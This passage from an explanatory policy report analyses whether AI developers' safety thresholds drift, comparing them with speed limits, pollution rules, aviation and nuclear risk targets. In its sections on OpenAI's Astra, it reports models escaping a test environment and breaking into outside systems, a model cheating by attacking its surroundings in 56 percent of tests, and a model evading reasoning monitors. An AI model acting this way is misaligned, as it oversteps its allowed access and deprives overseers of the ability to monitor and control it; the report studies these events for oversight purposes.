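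A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalty makes a published promise more credible, but it also gives a company a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. If many companies did this, the common practice that the act refers to would become weaker.

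New York nearly took a different approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court, rather than the developer, would ultimately have decided what was unreasonable, much as Hand did with the tugs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended act drops the ban and follows California's model, in which developers write their own frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

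In the EU, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter calls for "state of the art" methods, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best at the time. A company could therefore fall short of the code even if it did everything its peers considered best.

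That demanding standard applies to methods, such as how a company tests a model. Each company still defines and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under those criteria. But the EU's AI Office receives the company's framework and its report on each model, and the European Commission can demand changes or impose fines. A regulator could therefore reject a company's criteria, although the code sets no numerical threshold for it to apply.

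The code also lets a company skip certain requirements, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if its model is at least as safe as an existing "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must not foresee any materially different danger from it. A company can't use this exemption for a model that is more capable than any before it.

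A reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. A company must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Requiring the full assessment limits drift, because a model that qualified only by comparison can't serve as the reference for the next one. The exception for older models is closer to the 85th percentile rule, since it rests on the assumption that what was already on the market was safe enough.

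| Rule | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Role of common practice |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Each developer | Developers describe how they use industry-consensus best practices |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Ultimately the courts | Evidence of what is reasonable |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Each developer | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU code of practice | Each company, subject to EU oversight | Methods must go beyond best practice; some models can qualify by comparison |

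A company that complies with these laws could still lose a lawsuit, because American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care and not as a complete defence. A victim could argue, as the barge owners did, that the whole industry had neglected a cheap precaution.

### How far the best current practice would go

If common practice is to become the standard, the quality of the best current practice matters. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that fully meets every criterion scores 100 percent.

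Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice any company used for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap is largest for governance, where the combined best practices score 75 percent and the median score is 20 percent. For example, G42, an Emirati company, has a formal risk committee of senior managers and commits to annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework.

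But a standard assembled from peer practice would leave out any safeguard that no company has adopted. For example, none of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Nine of the twelve score zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the others score at most 10 percent. Even all twelve companies' best practices combined score only 39 percent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt good governance practices that are already available, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

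The shortage is especially serious for risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. No company scores as much as 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. Risk tolerance is the number a safety threshold needs most, and the industry has no good example to copy. When companies across an industry all leave it out, they commit the kind of common failure that Hand warned about.

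The scores measure only what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does. A framework gets credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Companies also keep changing their frameworks, and the scores for Anthropic are based on its policy from May 2025.

Some of the leading practices may also be easy to promise because the company is unlikely to need them soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the researchers consider frontier developers has the best score. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. So 54 percent is a rough estimate of how far written commitments could go if companies copied the best ones, not of the share of the risk that good practice could remove.

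### Practice-based rules that tighten

Some rules in other fields have limits based on existing practice and make conduct safer or cleaner. Those limits are usually based on what the best performers do, whereas the 85th percentile rule for speed limits accepts the speeds of all but the fastest 15% of drivers.

#### Toxic air pollution in the United States

The 1970 Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to limit each hazardous air pollutant to a level that protected health with an ample margin of safety. The agency struggled to decide on that level, especially for pollutants that might cause cancer at any dose, and in twenty years it set standards for only seven. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to start by basing its limits on what industry had already achieved.

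For types of plant with at least 30 sites, the limit for existing plants must now be at least as strict as the average emissions of the best-performing 12 percent. For types with fewer sites, it is based on the best five. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can set stricter limits than these minimums after considering costs.

Suppose the six cleanest of 50 plants emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. Their average, 4 grams, becomes the limit for all 50. If 85 percent of the plants emit no more than 20 grams, a rule modelled on the 85th percentile speed would set the limit at 20.

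If the EPA repeated the calculation after every plant had complied, the limit would fall again. The six cleanest plants would emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 grams, an average of 3.3. After many rounds, the limit would approach 2 grams, the level of the cleanest plant. The agency has to review its standards every eight years, but courts have allowed it to do so without recalculating this minimum. The limit therefore drops sharply once and tightens later only if the agency finds a reason, such as better technology.

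The 1990 law also requires the EPA to check, within eight years of setting a standard, whether the remaining risk to health is too high, and to tighten the standard if it is. Congress used existing industry practice to cut emissions quickly, then added a second stage to judge harm because even the cleanest plants in a dirty industry may be dangerous.

If the first stage of this method were applied to the twelve AI frameworks, the required score would be the average of the top five, about 26 percent, because there are fewer than 30 companies. That is well above the median of 18 percent. It is less than half of the 54 percent that a company would score by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion, a combination that may not exist at any company. Manufacturers have made a similar complaint about air pollution limits, arguing that the EPA bases the limit for each pollutant on different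 plants and so describes a "Franken-plant" that doesn't exist. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's method.

#### Energy efficiency in Japan

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, uses the most efficient product on the market as the starting point for a future standard. Officials also consider how much the technology is likely to improve. Manufacturers then have several years to bring the average efficiency of what they sell up to the target. They can still sell a less efficient model if they sell enough efficient ones to balance it.

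Japan's government expected refrigerators to become about 30 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, and reported an improvement of 55 percent. But the test conditions were unrealistic, and Japan later had to revise them because refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than the amount on their labels. A similar problem could affect AI if regulators ranked safeguards by a published test, because developers might learn to pass the test without stopping real attackers.

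The programme can also discourage the best companies, since a manufacturer that releases an unusually efficient product may face a harder target later. But its rivals face the same target and are further from it. When setting the target, officials can leave out a product that relies on rare or proprietary technology.

#### Railways in Europe

European railway rules allow a company to justify a new or changed system by comparing it with a similar one already in use. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in service, and it must be one that would still qualify for approval today. The company must also show that the new system is at least as safe.

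This rule mostly keeps safety steady. If a newly approved system turns out to be safer, it may become the comparison for later ones, but a more dangerous system should not get approval. The EU code's use of reference models is similar, although AI developers have much less experience with deployed models to draw on when showing that one was acceptably safe.

#### Why these rules don't loosen like speed limits

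The standard depends heavily on which group regulators copy. In the earlier example of 100 cars, a limit based on the slowest 12 drivers would be about 32 mph or less, compared with 42 mph under the 85th percentile rule. A best-performer rule also gives the worst performers no influence. If the dirtiest factory doubled its emissions, the average of the cleanest 12 percent would stay the same.

But a strict limit changes what companies do only if they have to obey it. A factory needs a permit and can install a filter, whereas most drivers on the example road would ignore a 32 mph sign. AI developers are more like factories, because there are few of them and a regulator could inspect each one.

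AI safeguards are harder to measure than mercury or electricity use because they have no unit comparable to grams or kilowatt-hours. A regulator could perhaps start with a narrow measure, such as the share of skilled attackers who get past each company's filter against biological misuse, and require every company to come close to the best result. Anthropic's promise of general upleveling, under which it tries to match a rival's better safeguard, is a voluntary version of this. Neither approach would show whether the industry's best filter is good enough.

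### The shared rules proposed in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the results. Some companies were already taking these steps in some form.

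The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the accord says it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". If that happened, practices the companies chose for themselves would become the legal standard.

The signatories have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Because each company sets its own standards, six companies could have six different minimums. An auditor might confirm that a company's controls meet its own standard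 without judging whether that standard is adequate.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The first limit and the test for passing it are still undecided, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

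OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing capability across companies using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report covering the proposal, gives his figures for the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Companies would agree on a value and promise not to go below it until monitoring and security had reached set milestones. They would need to use the same test text and scoring method, because perplexity depends on both.

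This would be a numerical capability threshold, and a developer could not relax it by pointing to a careless rival. But someone would still have to choose the number and show that it was low enough to keep the danger acceptable. Perplexity alone is weak evidence of whether a model can help build a weapon or escape human control, which is one reason OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

The same day, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments before training, mandatory outside testing, and government power to stop a model whose risks are unacceptable. Developers would also have to meet safety standards matched to capability thresholds.

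The only number InfoQ reports in these principles is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The period doesn't depend on what rivals do. A regulator could extend it, and an inspector could check it easily. But it limits speed and doesn't define how much risk is acceptable after the wait.

David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, objects that Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated a sample bill covering any model trained with 10^25 operations. Sacks estimates that this is about a hundredth of what today's leading models use, so the bill would burden much smaller companies. That number matters for competition, but it determines who has to follow the rules, not how safe they have to be.

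## Whether AI thresholds have loosened, and how far the speed-limit comparison holds

AI developers have rewritten their safety frameworks many times since 2023, and some later versions place weaker requirements on the developer. Loosening a rule can reflect new evidence about the danger, as when a town raises a speed limit because new cars do less damage to pedestrians. Raising the limit because everyone was already speeding would be drift. Likewise, an AI threshold has drifted upward if the developer loosened it, or the safeguards attached to it, because its models had reached the old level rather than because new evidence showed less danger.

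### A test for drift

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that helps more than 10 percent of novices complete a difficult laboratory step in making a pathogen. Its next model helps 15 percent complete it. If the developer raises the limit to 20 percent so that it can release the model, the limit has drifted. But if a careful trial shows that nearly all the novices who complete this step fail at the next one, the step mattered less than the developer thought, and a higher limit may be reasonable.

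These questions help to tell the two cases apart:

1. Would the new rule allow a model, with the same safeguards, that the old rule would have stopped or delayed?
2. Had the developer's models reached the old limit, or come close to it, when the rule changed?
3. Did the developer give evidence about the danger that it didn't have when it wrote the old rule?

A change counts as drift if the answers are yes, yes and no.

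Some changes are hard to classify because the developer made them in response to how well the rule worked. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic began to allow six months of model improvements between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is a valid lesson from experience, but it isn't evidence that the models were less dangerous.

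The test also relies on the developer's stated reasons being its real ones. One check is whether the developer tightens its rules when evidence points to more danger as readily as it loosens them when evidence points to less.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research four times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave |
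|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split the threshold into two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | To clarify which abilities call for safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Dropped the entry-level threshold in a rewrite of the whole policy | No separate reason; it explained the rewrite by the collective action problem |
| April 2026 | Changed how it decides whether the threshold has been met | To reflect its underlying intent better |
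| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | Such a trend might continue without accelerating |

Removing the entry-level threshold looks like the biggest loosening. In 2025, a model that could do a junior researcher's job would have met a threshold. Under the current policy, the threshold is met only if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if AI progress doubles in speed.

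But Anthropic had linked the entry-level threshold mainly to the danger of AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, and the current policy covers that danger separately. It has a threshold for AI systems that the company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly use that access for sabotage. A model could meet this threshold without being able to replace any researcher. Anthropic promises to report on such systems. It also expects to meet its own recommended standard for them, but doesn't guarantee that it will. So the new threshold may be as easy to reach as the old one, but Anthropic commits to less when a model reaches it.

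Suppose AI progress has been running at 10 units a year. Without AI tools it would now slow to 5, perhaps because computing power has become scarce, but the tools keep it at 10. They have doubled the pace of research compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. With its July 2026 change, Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI.

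This change narrowed the threshold when Anthropic's models were close to it. METR later found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed it. Anthropic justified the change by arguing about what the threshold is for, and gave no new evidence that heavily automated research is safer than it had thought. By the test, this comes close to drift. The main doubt is whether the old wording covered such a case, since Anthropic says the change settles a question that the wording left open.

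The change also had limited practical effect. Anthropic announced in November 2026, about four months after the change took effect, that it had met even the reworded threshold, so the change can't have delayed that announcement by more than about four months.

A less prominent change fits the definition of drift better. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting a model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal them. Before then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Later that month, Anthropic released the first model it applied the standard to.

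Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. The argument is sensible, although a thief could also publish stolen weights for anyone to use. But Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, and did so only when it would soon have to meet the standard.

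### OpenAI's Critical threshold and Astra

OpenAI's 2025 revision loosened its framework less than some accounts suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. But the old ceiling applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a dangerous model with very good safeguards under either version. The new version is somewhat less precise, because it replaced a score for the remaining risk with a judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

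OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a source of severe harm in that revision, saying it didn't meet the framework's criteria, which the same revision had introduced. OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage policies and offered no evidence that its models had become less persuasive.

Astra was a harder test, because OpenAI's rule for any model at the Critical level was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not yet done so in August 2026, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

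Some of the slowdown that followed had a different cause, a July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. Smaller-scale training continued.

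OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The announcement also said the safeguards were sufficient for release, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

Before release, OpenAI required protection against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. In its tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with disallowed cyber tasks, compared with 41 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who gets past this layer of protection has a more capable model to work with, so the remaining risk didn't necessarily fall by the same amount. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and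 added automatic monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions.

OpenAI tested the behaviour of Sol and Astra by giving them extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning.

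By the test, OpenAI did not let the threshold drift. It applied the 2025 definition of Critical to the first model that met it, and it treated the model as dangerous before it was sure. The weak point was the safeguards, because OpenAI had never specified what a Critical standard required. It decided what would be enough with a finished model awaiting release, then judged that it had done enough. Since there was no earlier safeguard standard to loosen, the test can't show whether the new one was too low.

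OpenAI has since said that it is rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the document dates from 2023 and that the rewrite comes as models approach or reach its Critical thresholds. The timing deserves suspicion, but the changes OpenAI has described would add safeguards earlier in training and extend monitoring. The new version can be judged by applying it to Astra. If a similar model with the same safeguards would face fewer restrictions than Astra did, and OpenAI has no new evidence about the danger, the framework will have drifted.

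### The Summer 2026 index

The broadest claim that developers have loosened their commitments comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies. It concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, and the highest-graded framework was Anthropic's, which received a B-minus.

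The companies' own documents strongly support the finding about pause pledges. Anthropic's case also meets the test for drift fairly clearly, because the company doubted that it could meet its own future standards and cited its rivals' conduct, but didn't argue that the danger had shrunk. The index is less precise about the other companies. It says Google DeepMind effectively voided its pledge and Meta backslid. The researcher who led the index's evidence-gathering went further in an interview with Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saying both companies had voided their commitments entirely.

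In February and April 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on what rivals do, about a year before Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. These dates don't fit well with one reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The exception Anthropic added in October 2024 may have influenced the two companies, but the index doesn't show that it did.

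The grades are weak evidence of a trend. xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai scored lower than in the previous edition and Meta scored higher, but the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers also relied mostly on what companies disclose. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so they could not consider OpenAI's response to Astra or Anthropic's pause in releasing new models that November.

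### Safeguards that grew stronger

Developers were also adding protections while they weakened some promises. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

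In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted its clause about other companies' safeguards. It receives credit in the index for extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and a say in who carries them out.

So far, developers have loosened their promises about future models while strengthening the safeguards on current ones. Stronger safeguards don't show that risk is falling, though. If a filter stops four-fifths of previously successful attacks, but each remaining attack does ten times as much damage, the expected harm doubles.

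### Two accounts of how organisations drift

Research on industrial accidents offers two explanations for why careful organisations come to accept more danger. They predict different things for AI.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. In 1981, engineers first found that hot gas had damaged a ring, which the design was not supposed to allow. They analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and kept flying. After each safe return, the damage seemed more normal, and they judged worse damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

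If AI developers follow this path, they will find warning signs, explain each one with a plausible technical argument, and treat the absence of a disaster as evidence that the argument was right. OpenAI did the opposite after the Hugging Face incident, when it stopped work and tightened its rules. Its decision to release Astra, which was harder to monitor than the previous model, is closer to the pattern. OpenAI reasoned that the problem appeared mainly when testers told the model to hide and that Astra was better behaved overall. That may be correct. On Vaughan's account, though, the next model could be even harder to monitor, and OpenAI would judge it against Astra.

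Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a different process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). People at work are under pressure to save money and effort, so they keep taking small shortcuts. Each usually does no visible harm because other protections remain in place. Over time, the organisation moves toward the boundary of safe operation, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is until an accident happens.

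On this account, safety can decline without anyone rewriting a threshold. A developer that stopped monitoring some of its work could do about 20 percent more of that work on the same computers, so there will be steady pressure to exempt one type of work after another. Staffing could shrink in the same way. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report.

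The Hugging Face incident fits Rasmussen's account in one respect. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but the boundary was not where it expected.

The test for drift can catch the process Vaughan described if that process leads a developer to rewrite its rules. It would miss the one Rasmussen described, in which practice changes but the rules stay the same. To find that kind of drift, someone has to check how much work a developer actually monitors and how long it spends testing.

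### Differences that make drift likelier in AI

The biggest difference between roads and AI is that driving speeds have a natural ceiling. In the model of the speed-limit loop, the limit settles because bends, engines and fear of crashing keep the part of drivers' behaviour that doesn't depend on the limit roughly constant. AI models, by contrast, become more capable with every generation. If the risk that developers would accept anyway rises by 1 unit a year, and each unit of loosening in a practice-based threshold leads them to accept another 0.5 units, accepted risk rises by 2 units a year and never settles.

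AI developers also get much less feedback from accidents. A busy street may have several injury crashes a year, so a bad speed limit soon shows up in the records. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, it would be about 99 percent. After a decade without a catastrophe, developers would therefore know very little about which risk they were running. Near misses such as the Hugging Face incident give some warning, but only of dangers that resemble them.

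Drivers who speed put themselves at risk along with everyone else. An AI company's staff would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but they would bear only a tiny share of the harm, while the company would keep most of the profit from taking the risk. Competition adds to the incentive to take risks, because a developer that falls behind can lose customers, researchers and investment, whereas a driver loses nothing by being overtaken.

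A percentile rule would be very unstable with so few companies. If 12 developers are ranked from safest to riskiest, the 85th percentile is the eleventh, or second-riskiest, because the first ten make up only 83 percent. If that company doubled its risk and was still safer than the riskiest, the limit for everyone would double. One driver among 100 could barely change a speed limit. No developer sets its thresholds by percentile, but some competitor clauses are even more sensitive, because a single rival with weak safeguards can be enough to activate them.

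### Differences that make drift less likely

Having only a dozen companies also helps, because outsiders can read every framework and compare it with the previous version, and so few companies can negotiate with one another. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

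AI thresholds also have no equivalent of the old California rule that pressed cities to raise a speed limit after a new survey. A developer must choose to loosen its threshold and, in most cases, publish the new version. Some thresholds also use a fixed baseline, so they don't move when models improve. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

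Developers can also stop more easily than traffic can. When OpenAI found a problem, it could pause a training run internally, without persuading millions of people to change their habits. It is uncertain whether OpenAI will do so when a pause means a delay of more than a few weeks.

### How strongly developers respond to one another

In the road studies, drivers changed their speed by between about 0.02 and 0.6 mph for each 1 mph change in the limit. The equivalent for AI would be how much more risk a developer accepts for each extra unit of risk its rivals accept, and nobody has measured it. The road figures can't be used instead, because they measure responses to a posted limit rather than to competitors.

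The answer depends heavily on which competitors developers watch. Suppose each of 12 developers has a response strength of 0.5 and follows the average of the other 11. If one decides to accept 1 more unit of risk, the industry total eventually rises by 2 units. But if the riskiest developer ignores its rivals and the other 11 all follow it, the total rises by 6.5 units, because each follower adds half a unit. A competitor clause tied to the least careful rival is therefore much more dangerous than one tied to typical practice, even if every company responds just as strongly.

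The limited evidence suggests that companies readily copy each other's documents. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Companies across the industry added clauses about competitors over the same few months, although growing competition could have led each to do so independently.

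Their conduct seems to respond less. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic held that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models three months later, which is too long a gap to treat as a response. OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra without waiting for its rivals to do the same. These few episodes can't give a reliable estimate, and developers might still respond strongly to a rival's carelessness even if they respond weakly to its caution.

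## Fixed harm targets in aviation, nuclear power and road safety

In aviation, nuclear power and some road networks, regulators start with a limit on harm and work back to what engineers may build. Several of these limits began as estimates of how dangerous an activity already was, or of risks that people already accepted, so they are not fully independent of practice. But most of them then stayed the same, unlike a speed limit that engineers reset after each survey.

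### Aviation: one in a billion

Airliner designers have to consider every "failure condition", meaning a dangerous state that one or more faults could cause, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The probability of a catastrophic condition should be no higher than about one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies to each condition separately, though people often quote it as a limit on all catastrophic failures together.

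The number goes back to Concorde. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces how British officials arrived at it in three steps:

1. In the 1960s they put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10 percent of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such faults.
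3. Adding up every possible fault to check that total proved impractical. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

In figures, that is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Only the first step describes how safe flying was. The second is a rough estimate, and the third is an assumption that made the paperwork manageable. The resulting standard was based on existing practice, because it required a new airliner's systems to be about as safe as those already in service. It became fixed because nobody recalculated it. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety they have produced in service acceptable.

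Less serious failures can be more frequent:

| Severity | Example of the effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

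For minor failures, the FAA accepts common industry practice and doesn't ask for a calculation. For catastrophic ones, it asks for a thorough analysis and applies a second rule, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. This rule has only narrow exceptions.

Suppose an aircraft has three independent control channels, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion, so the design just meets the limit. But if a fire that destroyed all three happened once in a million hours, the real risk would be a thousand times the limit. Designers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a burst tyre or the same maintenance mistake on every channel.

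Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. The FAA treats the calculation as one piece of evidence and warns that meeting the target isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen. It can also still accept a calculated risk of three in a billion, which is above the target.

#### What happened to air safety

Flying has become far safer since Concorde. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, pilot training and collision warnings all contributed, so the improvement isn't all due to the one-in-a-billion rule.

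The rule hasn't tightened as airlines' safety record has improved. In 2024, airlines worldwide had seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is about one fatal accident per 12 million hours from all causes, a slightly lower rate than the British officials allowed for faulty systems alone. A fixed target prevents safety from falling below the level originally chosen, but it doesn't by itself push anyone to do better.

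The worst recent failure came from a misjudgment about which limit applied. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classified that malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it, so the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures didn't apply. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond.

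Regulators are also applying the number to aircraft with almost no accident history. The European regulator plans to use it for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A threshold based on existing practice would be of little use for air taxis, because there is hardly any practice to measure.

### Nuclear power in Britain: two levels and a duty between them

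In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), which set out Britain's nuclear limits.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors, still uses the same structure. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) divides risk into three regions. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. A risk between those levels is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. For workers, the upper level is 1 in 1,000 per year.

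These numbers were also based on risks people already faced. One in 1,000 was roughly the yearly risk of death in Britain's most dangerous ordinary jobs, and 1 in 10,000 was close to the average person's risk of dying in a road accident. But because the limits were based on risks in life generally, the nuclear industry couldn't loosen its own limit by being careless.

ONR sets its limits for the public as an individual's risk of death per year, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives them "per plant-year". For accidents, ONR adds up the risk from every facility on a site to the person outside it who is most at risk. If 50,000 people near a plant each had a 1 in a million yearly risk, one of them would die every 20 years on average, and the plant could still be in the broadly acceptable region. A limit of one expected death per million plant-years would be 50,000 times stricter.

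Limits on each person's risk can be met even when an accident could kill many people, so ONR has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more, counting later deaths from cancer. The upper level is 1 in 100,000 per year for a site, and the lower level is 1 in 10 million.

#### What "reasonably practicable" requires

Under British law, an operator must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk the measure would avert. Suppose a filter costs £3 million and would prevent £1 million of expected harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. To leave it out, a British operator would still have to show that a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which is harder when the existing risk is higher.

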